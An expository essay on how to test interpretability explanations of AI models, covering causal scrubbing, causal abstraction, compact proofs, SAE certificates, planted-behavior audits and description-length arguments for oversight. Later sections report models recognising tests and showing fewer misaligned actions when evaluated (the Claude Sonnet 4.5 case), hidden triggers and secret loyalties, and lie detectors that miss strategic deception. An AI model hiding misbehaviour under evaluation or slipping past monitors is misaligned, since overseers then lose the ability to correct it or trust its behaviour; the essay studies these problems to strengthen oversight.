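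A confidence estimate would help readers decide which claims to check first. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways to get one from oracles used to recover a secret word that a model had learned but did not reveal. When the auditor could list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one gave the best-calibrated estimates. Without a list, the auditor could use examples with known answers to adjust the oracle's own probability for its answer, which worked as well as asking it twenty times. Auditors looking for an unknown problem may have neither a list nor such examples.

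Dingeto changes the model under study so that a probe can check the explanation's claims. During training, extra classifiers help keep chosen information easy to read from the model's activations. The researcher then fits a new probe and compares its readings with the explanation. In Pythia-160M, with 64 chosen words, the probe distinguished true from false claims about these words with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. The method requires access to the model's training and covers only information chosen in advance. Most of the benefit also disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers. The probe checks only whether the activation contains a word, not whether the model uses it, and when Dingeto patched the activations, the model's behavior barely changed.

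## Tests that a wrong summary is unlikely to pass

Like Dingeto's probe, most tests catch only some kinds of error, so it helps to ask which errors a given test would have caught. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false claim would probably have failed it, and argues that passing counts as good evidence only when the test was severe. For a particular error $E$ in a summary,

$$\text{severity against }E = 1-P(\text{pass}\mid\text{the summary has error }E)$$

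The audit of expense claims shows why we have to specify which error a test is meant to catch. If one mismatch is enough to reject a rule, checking 300 random claims is a severe test for an exception that affects 1 in 100 claims, but nearly useless for one that affects 1 in 10,000.

The next table ranks four tests from least to most demanding, although the order is rough because they catch different errors.

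| Test | What it can rule out | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| SAE certificate | Reconstructions that destroy most of a model's ability to predict text | Thousands of texts, sometimes hundreds of thousands |
| Causal scrubbing | Missing pathways and misnamed quantities, unless the errors cancel | A precise hypothesis and many runs of the model |
| Causal abstraction with a restricted map | Wrong accounts of how quantities combine to give the answer | A full algorithm and a guess about where the model stores each quantity |
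| Compact proof | Accounts too inaccurate or incomplete to support a guarantee | Substantial mathematical work, so far on tiny networks |

Audits of models with planted behaviors are not in the table because they test a method of investigation rather than one summary.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about a model by making all the activation replacements that the hypothesis implies are harmless. The AI safety organization Redwood Research introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). In an example from Miller and colleagues, if a component detects whether a number is even, replacing its activation with one from a different even number should not change the model's output.

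The researcher states the hypothesis as a small graph whose nodes are quantities such as "the request involves violence", and matches each node to a part of the model. Take the model with two internal alarms, one for violence and one for fraud, which refuses if either is on. The test then works as follows:

1. Pick a random reference request, such as one that involves violence but not fraud.
2. Give the violence alarm its activation from another random request that involves violence, and the fraud alarm its activation from another request that doesn't involve fraud.
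3. Give every part that the hypothesis calls irrelevant its activation from a random request.
4. If the hypothesis also says what feeds into each alarm, make the same kinds of replacement there, working back to the input.
5. Compute the output from these activations, compare it with the correct answer for the reference request, and average over many repetitions.

Redwood Research reports the result as the share of performance recovered:

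$$\text{recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss after randomly reassigning the correct answers. In a small example, the error rate can stand in for the loss. Suppose requests are equally likely to involve violence, fraud, both or neither, and the model always answers correctly. Shuffling the correct answers gives an error rate of 37.5%. Under the correct hypothesis, the model still makes no errors after scrubbing, so the hypothesis recovers 100%. A hypothesis that mentions only the violence alarm lets the researcher replace the fraud alarm's activation at random. The model is then wrong on half of the requests without violence, or 25% of all requests, so the hypothesis recovers only 33%.

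The test has been hard to pass on real networks. Redwood Research studied a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. It hypothesized that two attention heads check the overall count and the first character, and that a third checks that the nesting depth never goes negative. Specifying where only the first two heads get their information recovered 88% of performance. Specifying this for only the third head recovered 84%, and specifying it for all three recovered 72%. More specific hypotheses allow more replacements, so they have more chances to fail.

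The standard account of how a two-layer model does induction (copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the current text) recovered only 35%, which showed that the account was badly incomplete. The figure rose to 86% after Redwood Research added several pathways to the account.

The meaning of the 86% figure is less clear. One author later wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", and suggested judging explanations by whether they help with another task, such as finding inputs that make the model fail. That seems a good complement to scrubbing, although the highlighting system described earlier shows that an unfaithful explanation can also be useful.

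Researchers still often use easier tests. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that its circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, and that even one part of that test was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. The paper argues that mean ablation is still unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because unnatural activations should usually hurt performance. This is plausible, but the IOI circuits that scored well over 100% with average activations show that we can't assume it.

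### When errors cancel

Causal scrubbing can also pass a false hypothesis. Suppose a model estimates the total cost of orders. Half the orders have a delivery adjustment of +1 dollar and half have −1 dollar. The model adds the adjustment correctly but always overestimates the total by 2 dollars. Someone proposes that the model ignores the adjustment, so the test replaces each order's adjustment with the adjustment from a randomly chosen order.

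| True adjustment | Replacement | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

The average error is 2 dollars both before and after the replacements, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of performance. The replacements make some estimates better and others worse by the same amount. Looking at individual orders would reveal this, and so would the average squared error, which rises from 4 to 6. This can happen because the original model makes mistakes. If it were always right, no replacement could improve an estimate, so nothing would offset the ones made worse.

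Redwood Research describes a more realistic version, in which a model has one circuit that uses a rule of thumb and another that suppresses it when it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule works, the second circuit only hurts performance, so a hypothesis that leaves out that circuit can seem to explain all of the model's performance on those inputs.

Scrubbing also can't distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the dataset. In the first table for the toy refusal model, the model refused exactly the requests that ended in a question mark. If a researcher labels the refusal score "ends in a question mark", the test will swap scores only between the two refused requests or between the two answered ones. No response changes, so the wrong label passes. Adding "Give me instructions for a bomb." to the data would expose the error.

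Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the score most. If the account were false, the adversary would be looking for the mechanism it leaves out. This adds computation to a test that already requires a lot. Scrubbing visits a component once for every path between it and the output, so the computation can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

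### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should not change the relevant behavior. Causal abstraction also makes swaps that should change the answer in a predicted way, such as copying a carry from one addition problem into another. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* ranks full causal abstraction as the strictest of these tests and causal scrubbing as the most permissive.

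The researcher proposes an algorithm $A$ and a translation $\tau$ from the states of the model $M$ to the states of the algorithm. If $I$ is an intervention on the model and $I'$ is the matching intervention on the algorithm, the requirement is

$$\tau\big(M\text{ after }I\big)=A\text{ after }I'$$

Intervening on the model and then translating its state into the algorithm's variables must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. Nobody can test every intervention on a large model, so researchers swap in values that arise on real inputs and report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps with the predicted outcome.

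The model may spread one quantity over many neurons. Distributed alignment search, which Li and colleagues also describe, handles this by learning a rotation of the activation. The researcher rotates the base and source activations, copies $k$ coordinates from the source, and rotates back:

$$h_{\text{new}}=\phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}_k(\phi(h_b),\phi(h_s))\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require $\phi$ to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, any algorithm that solves the task fits any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that there are countably many possible inputs, that each layer keeps different inputs distinct, and that for every output, each layer has some activation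 that produces it. The network also needs enough room to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

The model that memorized its sums shows how this can happen. Copying a carry into 12 + 34 should change the answer from 46 to 56. A complicated enough map can recover "12 + 34" from the activation, compute that the answer with a carry is 56, and supply an unused activation very close to the one for 22 + 34. The model then looks up 56 and passes the test even though it contains no carry, because the map has done the arithmetic.

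The proof shows only that such a map exists, and the map could be impossible to learn from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters and tested them on held-out examples of the indirect object task. The proposed algorithm detects whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA and uses that to pick the answer. With a nonlinear map, IIA reached 100% even for randomly initialized models. It was also high for small trained models that can't do the task, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

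With such a flexible map, a summary would very likely pass even if the network computed nothing of the kind. Linear maps gave a much better test. In the 410-million-parameter model, they came close to perfect IIA only late in training, at about the time the model learned the task.

Restricting the map to linear functions restores much of the test's value but assumes the model stores the quantity linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that researchers had found nonlinear representations in small networks but knew of no causal variable stored nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model. The assumption was therefore reasonable for such models, though it could still be wrong for a particular quantity. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complicated the map may be. One practical answer is to report IIA at several levels of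 complexity, with a random network at each level for comparison.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement under interventions doesn't show where the model represents each variable. That requires a further condition, which assigns each variable its own separate part of the model. A failed test can also be misleading, because the researcher has to guess which alignment to try. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that a wrong guess can miss a causal structure that exists.

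### Explanations that shorten a proof

All of these tests use a sample of inputs or interventions, whereas a proof can cover every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) evaluates an explanation by how much it shortens a proof of a lower bound on a model's accuracy.

The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy and needs no explanation of the model, but the proof is far too long for any realistic model. An explanation can shorten the proof by showing that the model processes many inputs the same way. The proof then has to use the worst possible values for whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose the explained part of a model puts the right answer ahead by 5 points. The proof counts the answer as correct if the rest of the model can reduce that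 lead by at most 3, but as wrong if the rest might reduce it by 6, even when the model gets it right.

The guarantee is therefore sound whether or not the explanation is true. A false explanation can only produce a weak guarantee or a long proof, and its errors can't cancel out as they did with the order totals.

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 one-layer transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs. The models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copy the number that gets the most attention. The next table compares three proofs.

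| What the proof uses | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it checks every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The model's division into three separate paths | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also the way attention grows with the size of the number | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The shortest of these proofs relies most on understanding the model, but its guarantee is the weakest because the explanation isn't exact. The models' attention depends almost entirely on one direction, which represents the size of the number, and several proofs left out the rest. In models where that direction was more dominant, proofs of the same length tended to give better guarantees. This is some evidence that the method gives better guarantees when the explanation is more accurate.

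The main obstacle is that worst-case errors multiply. If each of ten steps could increase an error by up to 50%, the proof has to allow for a final error about 58 times as large, even if real errors mostly average out. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately instead of simplifying their product, the possible error became orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up. If so, some correct explanations of large models will never lead to a useful proof.

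*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that researchers can apply this test to a mechanistic explanation from any source. They could therefore use it to grade explanations written by an AI without having to trust the AI.

### A dispute about group operations

Proofs of this kind have helped with a disagreement between published explanations of networks that learn to combine two permutations. Five objects have 120 permutations, which make 14,400 ordered pairs. Given a pair, the network must name the single permutation that has the same effect as performing both in order. Mathematicians call a set with this kind of operation a group.

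Chughtai and colleagues (2023) noticed that each neuron's weights come from one of the standard ways of writing permutations as matrices. They proposed that the network turns both inputs into matrices, multiplies them, and reads the answer from the product. Stander and colleagues then studied the same task and found that neurons respond identically to families of permutations, such as all those that move object 2 to position 4. They proposed instead that each neuron checks whether the answer belongs to one family and, if it doesn't, raises the scores of permutations outside that family.

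Stander and colleagues supported their account with interventions. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated these interventions on a network for which the account could not be true, and got results in the same direction. The interventions were therefore weak evidence for the account.

Wu and colleagues found that both earlier papers had described real properties of individual neurons but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. In their own account, the network learns a small set of points that permutations rearrange among themselves. For five objects, these can be five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, with one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points. Adding up the neurons gives each candidate answer $z$ for inputs $x$ and $y$ a score that depends only on

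$$x^{-1}\,z\,y^{-1}$$

where $x^{-1}$ undoes $x$. For the correct answer, $z=xy$, this expression is always the permutation that moves nothing. Every pair of inputs therefore produces the same 120 scores, just attached to different answers. If the correct answer has the highest score for one pair, it has the highest score for all 14,400. A proof can check an idealized network with a single run, then bound how far the real network differs from it.

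Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and tried to prove a minimum accuracy for each. The minimum they could prove from the account based on families was 0% every time. With the new account, it averaged 50.4% and took about a third as long to compute as checking every pair (0.75 seconds against 2.20). It was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others.

The researchers examined the failures and found many networks that didn't fit their explanation. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of points, and in others a quantity that should have been the same for all pairs varied. Among the 55 networks without either problem, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The proofs had revealed a gap in the explanation, even though all of the networks had the properties that the two earlier papers described.

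The new account also explained the old puzzle of why networks learn one kind of matrix much more often than another of the same dimension. The smallest suitable set of points has five members for the common kind and ten for the rare kind, so networks need at least 25 neurons to learn the common kind and at least 100 to learn the rare one.

A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the earlier work. Turning an informal explanation into a proof requires many choices, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions about the families account may have been too harsh. A strong guarantee is good evidence for an explanation, but a weak one may only mean that nobody has found the right proof. Interventions can have the opposite pattern, as they did here, so the two tests complement each other.

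### What an SAE certificate certifies

For larger models, a statistical guarantee is more realistic than a proof over all inputs. In June 2026, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal published one for SAEs. They first collect every latent that is active on a set of calibration texts. They then run the model on new texts, using reconstructions built only from those latents. If $R$ is the average loss on text of this kind, $M$ is the original model and $S$ is the model with the restricted reconstruction, then

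$$R(M)\le R(S)+\epsilon+\Delta\eta$$

The bound has three terms:

- $R(S)$ is the loss of the model when it runs on the restricted reconstruction.
- $\epsilon$ is the average absolute change in loss caused by the ordinary SAE reconstruction.
- $\eta$ is the share of texts that need a latent missing from the calibration set, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss.

The full certificate adds a margin for the limited number of texts. It counts as informative if the total is lower than the loss from guessing every token with equal probability.

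That threshold is very low, so an SAE can pass the test even if it changes most of the model's predictions. For an SAE at layer 20 of Llama-3-8B, the three terms are 8.73, 3.45 and 0.34 bits per token, for a total of 12.52. Uniform guessing would give 16.97, so the SAE passes with enough texts. Yet when its reconstruction replaced the original activation, the model's top next token stayed the same only 36% of the time. The test did reject the SAEs at layers 4 to 16, where the reconstructions were even worse.

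The certificate is meant to show whether the reconstruction keeps enough information to say anything useful about the model's average performance. It isn't the best way to bound the model's loss, since measuring the original model directly gives about 5.3 bits and needs no SAE.

As Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal make clear, the certificate does not test what the latents mean. Swapping the labels "deception" and "French cooking" would leave all three terms unchanged, so the certificate cannot detect a wrong label, however small the total.

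### Models with planted behaviors

Developers can test whether a method catches real problems by planting one first. They train a model to have a hidden behavior, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. The developers know the answer, so they can count how often the auditors succeed.

In 2025, Anthropic gave four teams a model with a planted objective of exploiting the biases of reward models. Three teams found the objective. All three had access to the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. Four teams are too few for a precise success rate, and the three teams may have learned a lot from the training data alone. Later that year, Anthropic tested AI agents on a similar audit. A single agent identified the underlying cause in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. In 2026, NLAs helped auditors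 succeed without the training data, as described in the previous section.

These audits severely test whether a method can find that kind of behavior, but a method that passes them may still fail to find behavior that nobody planted. NLAs did not help with the natural cases that Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied.

The audits should also include models with nothing planted. If an auditor reports a secret loyalty in eight of ten models that have one, but also in seven of ten ordinary models, another such report is very weak evidence that a model has a secret loyalty.

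### A sequence of checks

It makes sense to start with the cheap tests that eliminate the most wrong summaries. A reasonable order is:

1. Write down the claim, its intended use and the range of inputs. Name the most worrying way it could be wrong, and decide what result would count against it.
2. Run the same analysis on a null baseline, such as a random network. If the score is about as high there, find a better score before going further.
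3. Test predictions on new inputs, with results for each subgroup and for the worst cases. Include inputs that separate the claimed property from its usual companions. For a summary that only has to predict behavior, this may be enough.
4. If the claim is causal, intervene. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends checking that the code really removes what it is supposed to remove, using a continuous measure that still has room to fall, and comparing the effect with matched components on data that played no part in choosing the target. A model that already fails a task can't show any further loss of accuracy.
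5. If the claim describes a mechanism, write it as a graph and use causal scrubbing. Compare results input by input so that errors can't cancel, and ask someone else to look for a missing pathway.
6. If the claim says that the model computes a particular quantity, add swaps that should change the answer. Use the simplest map that works and give a random network a map of the same complexity.
7. If the summary relies on an SAE, report how much the reconstruction changes the output. Test the labels separately.
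8. If the network is small enough, try to prove a guarantee from the explanation. Look for the cause if the guarantee is weak, but don't treat it as a refutation.
9. Before using a method to search for unknown problems, try it on models with planted behaviors and on ordinary models, without telling the auditors which is which.

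## Whether oversight should rely on the simplest adequate account

Even after careful testing, an overseer may have several accounts of the same model that all pass, some much shorter than others. One argument for relying on the shortest has four premises:

1. Overseers can check only short accounts.
2. Of the accounts that fit the evidence equally well, the shorter is likelier to hold in new cases.
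3. A good fit on the audited cases carries over to the cases that matter.
4. The errors that remain are tolerable, or someone will notice them.

Together, the four premises imply that overseers should rely on the simplest adequate account. All four are reasonable, but each fails in some situations that overseers care about a lot.

### What overseers can check

Oversight is limited by money and reading time. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told 80,000 Hours that monitors must be cheap, because one that doubles the cost of running Gemini also doubles the budget Google needs for it. According to Anthropic, an NLA generates hundreds of tokens per activation, so running one over every token of a long transcript is impractical. At 300 tokens per explanation, a 10,000-token transcript would produce 3 million tokens, which would take a person about 150 hours to read.

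One objection is that overseers can delegate the reading. Cammarata wants AI agents to test explanations of neurons "at agentic scale", running far more experiments than people could. But the overseer then reads the agents' report, another compressed summary that can be wrong in the same ways. Delegation is safer when the checking is mechanical, as with compact proofs.

Another objection is that short accounts can be hard to check. "This model never deceives its users" is six words long, and no feasible audit could establish it. A list of a thousand predicted answers is much longer, but anyone with access to the model can check it line by line.

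The limit on an account's length is also looser than the argument requires. English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, so a 60-bit account is about one short sentence. An overseer with time to read a page can read dozens of exceptions. Limited reading time is a good reason to prefer a page to a book, but not to prefer "It approves claims under 500 dollars" to a version that also includes the project code.

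### Why a shorter account might predict better

People often prefer simple explanations even when the evidence favors complicated ones, as Lombrozo's students did, so the preference alone is not evidence that a simple explanation is true. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues in *Ockham's Razors* (2015) that simplicity is a reason to favor an explanation only when something about the subject makes simplicity a guide to truth or accurate prediction.

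These two can come apart. Compare the claim that a model uses exactly one direction for refusal with the claim that it uses at most ten. Whenever the first claim is true, the second is true as well, so the simpler claim can't be more probable. It may still lead to better predictions. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed in the 1970s how to estimate this for a model with $k$ adjustable parameters:

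$$\text{expected fit to new data}\approx\text{log-likelihood of the old data}-k$$

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. Each extra parameter makes it easier to fit chance patterns in the sample, and subtracting $k$, the number of parameters, corrects for this. Suppose an account with one parameter has a log-likelihood of −120 and an account with ten has −115. Their scores are −121 and −125, so the simpler account should predict new data better even though it fits the old data worse. This supports the second premise, but only when the new data come from the same source as the old.

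A counting argument gives similar support. At most $2^L$ different accounts can be written in $L$ bits. If an account is wrong about a share $\epsilon$ of cases, it will match the model on $n$ random cases with probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$. The chance that any account with at least that error rate matches all $n$ is therefore at most

$$2^L(1-\epsilon)^n$$

The chance that any 20-bit account with an error rate of at least 1% matches every test is below 5% after about 1,680 tests. For 60-bit accounts, it takes about 4,440 tests. Short accounts need less evidence because there are fewer of them, not because the world is simple. Any list of a million accounts would get about the same guarantee as the 20-bit accounts if someone wrote it down in advance, even if every account were long and convoluted.

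Neither argument covers new kinds of input, where the record of simple accounts is not encouraging. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, reports that the company's interpretability team had expected probes that use a few SAE latents to generalize better to unfamiliar data, because a classifier with interpretable parts should be more robust. The prediction proved largely false.

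### Counting the exceptions

Accounts rarely fit equally well, so overseers need a way to trade length against fit. Jorma Rissanen proposed one in 1978, the principle of minimum description length. It favors the account with the smallest total number of bits, counting both the account and a list of what it gets wrong. If an account takes $L$ bits and makes $k$ errors in $n$ yes-or-no decisions, the total is

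$$L+\log_2\binom{n}{k}$$

The second term is the number of bits needed to say which $k$ decisions the account gets wrong. (Stating $k$ itself takes a few more, but these are the same for any two accounts of the same decisions.)

The expense-claim model approves claims under 500 dollars but does the opposite when a claim carries a certain project code. Suppose a rule that omits the code takes 20 bits to state and mispredicts 1% of the model's decisions, while a rule that includes the code takes 60 bits and mispredicts 0.05%. The remaining errors come from a few other quirks in the model. The table uses the expected number of errors, rounded to a whole number.

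| Audited decisions | Errors, short rule | Total bits, short rule | Errors, long rule | Total bits, long rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 27 | 0 | 60 |
| 300 | 3 | 42 | 0 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 823 | 5 | 120 |

The short rule wins the small audits and loses the large one badly. On average, listing errors costs about 0.0808 bits per decision with the short rule and 0.0062 with the long one. The extra 40 bits therefore pay for themselves after about

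$$\frac{40}{0.0808-0.0062}\approx 540\text{ decisions}$$

Below that number, description length favors treating the exception as noise. This is sensible for 100 decisions, where a single mismatch could easily be an accident and a rule with a special clause for every accident would predict poorly. It is more worrying for 300 decisions, because an audit of that size includes three claims with the code on average. Listing three errors takes only 22 bits, so description length still favors the short rule even though the auditor has the evidence against it.

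An auditor who already suspects the code needs far fewer claims if they choose which ones to test. With 50 claims that carry the code and 50 that don't, the short rule makes about 50 errors. Listing them takes 96 bits, which brings the short rule's total to 116, so 100 claims are enough to favor the long rule.

Even an auditor who suspects nothing can keep the list of errors. The 42 bits in the table include that list, but people who publish a summary usually give only the rule and an accuracy figure. A later reader might notice that the three mismatched claims share a code, but only if the summary includes the list.

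### Length depends on the language

The 40 extra bits depend on the description language as well as the model. If the company's software already has a category called "restricted project", the long rule might take only 25 bits, and it would win after about 67 decisions instead of 540. The lengths of the shortest descriptions in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a fixed amount, because a program can translate one language into the other. That amount becomes negligible with enough data, but a translation program can easily take thousands of bits, far more than the difference between most rival summaries.

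When an account refers to SAE latents, much of its complexity can be hidden in the SAE's dictionary. Naming one latent in a dictionary of 65,536 takes 16 bits, so "This latent causes refusal" seems very short. But if the activations have 2,304 entries, the directions in the dictionary contain about 151 million numbers. Leaving these numbers out of the account's length is fair if researchers trained the dictionary beforehand and use it for many accounts, but not if they trained one dictionary after another until a convenient latent appeared.

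Sometimes neither language is simpler in itself. In the Othello experiment, "mine" means black when black is to move and white otherwise. But one could also start with "mine" and define "black" as mine when black is to move and the opponent's otherwise. The probes worked much better with "mine", so evidence from the model can help an auditor choose the language. An auditor without such evidence should at least settle on a language before looking at the results.

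Daniel Dennett argued in his 1991 paper "Real Patterns" that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list, even if nobody has found that description. His example is a row of black squares printed with different amounts of noise. If the picture has 900 dots, a full list takes 900 bits. If the noise flips 1% of the dots, describing the squares and listing the flipped dots takes about 70 bits. With 25% flipped, it takes about 725 bits, which is still shorter than the full list. With half of them flipped, no compression is possible, and the squares are no longer a pattern in the picture.

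Dennett accepts that two observers can find different real patterns in the same data, one simpler but noisier, and thinks the choice between them can depend on what each observer wants. The two expense rules are like this. Both are far shorter than a full list of the model's decisions, which takes 10,000 bits for 10,000 claims if the model approves half of them. "It approves claims under 500 dollars" is a real pattern in what the model does, but it is useless for catching an employee who abuses the project code. So even a real pattern can be inadequate, and the choice shouldn't be left to an observer's preference when other people will bear the consequences of the errors.

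### Surprise accounting

Description length applies to a set of outputs, so it can favor an account that has nothing to do with how the model works. For example, a table of the answers given by the addition model that memorized 8,100 sums takes about 61,000 bits. The procedure of adding the units and carrying a one takes far fewer bits and makes no errors on two-digit sums, so description length strongly favors it, although the model never carries a one.

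ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a related measure for explanations of why a network behaves as it does. (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group.) The measure is the number of bits of surprise that remain once someone has the explanation:

$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise given the explanation}$$

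The first term counts the things in the explanation that just happened to be so. The second measures how unlikely the behavior would still be if everything the explanation leaves out were random.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each true or false. The same inputs go into a top half and a bottom half, and a final gate combines the two results. The wiring looks random, yet the output is true for all 256 combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, each true output counts as one bit of surprise, like the result of a fair coin flip, for a total of 256 bits.

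The final gate is an OR, which takes 1 bit to specify because it could have been an AND. An OR gate gives "true" three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so the remaining surprise at this point is $256\log_2(4/3)$, or about 106 bits. The NOT gates in the two halves follow a regular pattern, and wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Together these facts imply that the bottom half always gives the opposite of the top half. The final OR is therefore always true, so no surprise remains.

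| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The best explanation here is the longest. The one-bit explanation is correct but incomplete, and its total is more than four times as high. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates (third row) takes 15 bits and saves barely more than 15, so an investigator who builds up an account step by step and stops when extra detail no longer seems worthwhile could stop one step before the answer.

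The example also shows how surprise accounting differs from describing the outputs. "Always true" describes all 256 outputs in a few bits, but it doesn't explain why this circuit produces them. ARC applies the same reasoning to a network that memorizes facts, where a lookup table is good enough if no other explanation has a lower total surprise. A lookup table is probably the right explanation for the addition model, since the network contains no carry that a shorter explanation could use.

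Surprise accounting still depends on the choice of description language. The final OR gate counts as 1 bit of surprise only if AND and OR were the only options and equally likely. If all 16 possible two-input gates were equally likely, the same observation would count as 4 bits.

ARC calls explanations of this kind heuristic because they assume there is no further structure until someone points it out. Mathematicians reason this way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, though nobody had proved this when ARC wrote. Compact proofs instead assume the worst case, and ARC considers them unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. On the small network that finds the largest of several numbers, estimates from a heuristic explanation were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

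However, a heuristic estimate can be badly wrong if a model has a hidden trigger, since a trigger is structure that nobody has pointed out. ARC hopes that a thorough enough search will find such structure, and suggests building the explanation alongside the model during training, partly to account for possible backdoors. This plan is sensible, but it has the same incentive problem as the small audit. A trigger that almost never affects the model's performance adds very little to the total surprise of that performance, so explaining the trigger can easily take more bits than it saves.

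### From audited cases to the cases that matter

The third premise is that an account that fits the tested cases will also fit new ones. This is doubtful for capable models because they can respond differently when they are being tested. Google DeepMind describes an example from Anthropic's pre-release evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The simplest account, that the model doesn't misbehave, fit every case. But the model had become much better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

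Anthropic later found signs of evaluation awareness in NLA explanations on 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% of problems on a popular coding benchmark and under 1% in ordinary conversations. Even if these signs reflect artificial-sounding prompts rather than a belief about being tested, the model's internal state differs between auditors' tests and the ordinary use they want to know about.

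A defender of the premise can reply that auditors can correct for this, as the researchers did with Sonnet 4.5. They didn't need a complete account of the model, and a direction derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts worked best. Google DeepMind cautions that it's hard to verify that such a change reveals behavior the model was suppressing rather than a side effect of the intervention. The 8% is therefore good evidence that the 0% was misleading, but weaker evidence about how the model behaves in real use.

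Choosing the best of many accounts can also inflate its fit. Suppose an AI agent proposes 1,000 accounts, each of which is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. On an audit of 100 cases, there is an 86% chance that at least one account gets 98 or more right. If the overseer keeps the best account and sees only its score, that account will look nearly perfect. The counting argument corrects for this by penalizing the chosen account for the roughly 10 bits it takes to pick one of 1,000. A simpler remedy is to test the chosen account on new cases, where a lucky account will fall back to about 90%.

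New cases of the same kind will not help with rare cases, though. Ruling out an error rate of one in a million with 95% confidence takes about 3 million cases without an error, and a popular model might make that many decisions in an hour.

### Costly errors and unnoticed ones

Whether the remaining errors are tolerable depends on what they cost. If $q_i$ is how often cases of type $i$ come up in use, $e_i$ is how often the account is wrong about them, and $c_i$ is the cost of each error, then the expected cost per decision is

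$$\sum_i q_i\,e_i\,c_i$$

Description length uses the frequencies in the audit instead of $q_i$, and it treats all errors alike. Suppose one account is wrong about 1% of decisions and each error costs 10 dollars, while another of the same length is wrong about 0.01% and each error costs 10,000 dollars. The second has a much better fidelity score and a lower description length. But over 10,000 decisions, its errors cost 10,000 dollars on average, compared with 1,000 dollars for the first.

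One could define an adequate account as one whose errors are expected to do little harm in the cases that will come up in use. The argument for the simplest adequate account then becomes quite convincing, because an account has to handle the cases where errors do the most harm before its length is considered. But the argument also settles much less, because nearly all of the difficulty is in showing that an account is adequate, and simplicity only decides between the accounts that are left.

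The alternative in the fourth premise is that someone will notice the errors. This is plausible for expense claims, since a wrongly approved payment leaves a record that an accountant may find. The failures that concern overseers most are often harder to see. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions and fail on real strategic deception. It raises no alarm when it fails, so the person watching it can't tell a deceptive model from an honest one.

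Using several checks helps if they fail for different reasons. Two monitors that each miss 10% of dangerous actions will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but may still miss 10% if both depend on the same cue. Two summaries built from the same activations and audited on the same prompts are more likely to share errors than, say, a probe and a person who inspects the files the model changed.

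### What different researchers would accept

Researchers disagree about how much of this risk to take. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the dangers of interpretability research. They also treat pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as separate research orientations. Another option is to use only models that don't need a separate account.

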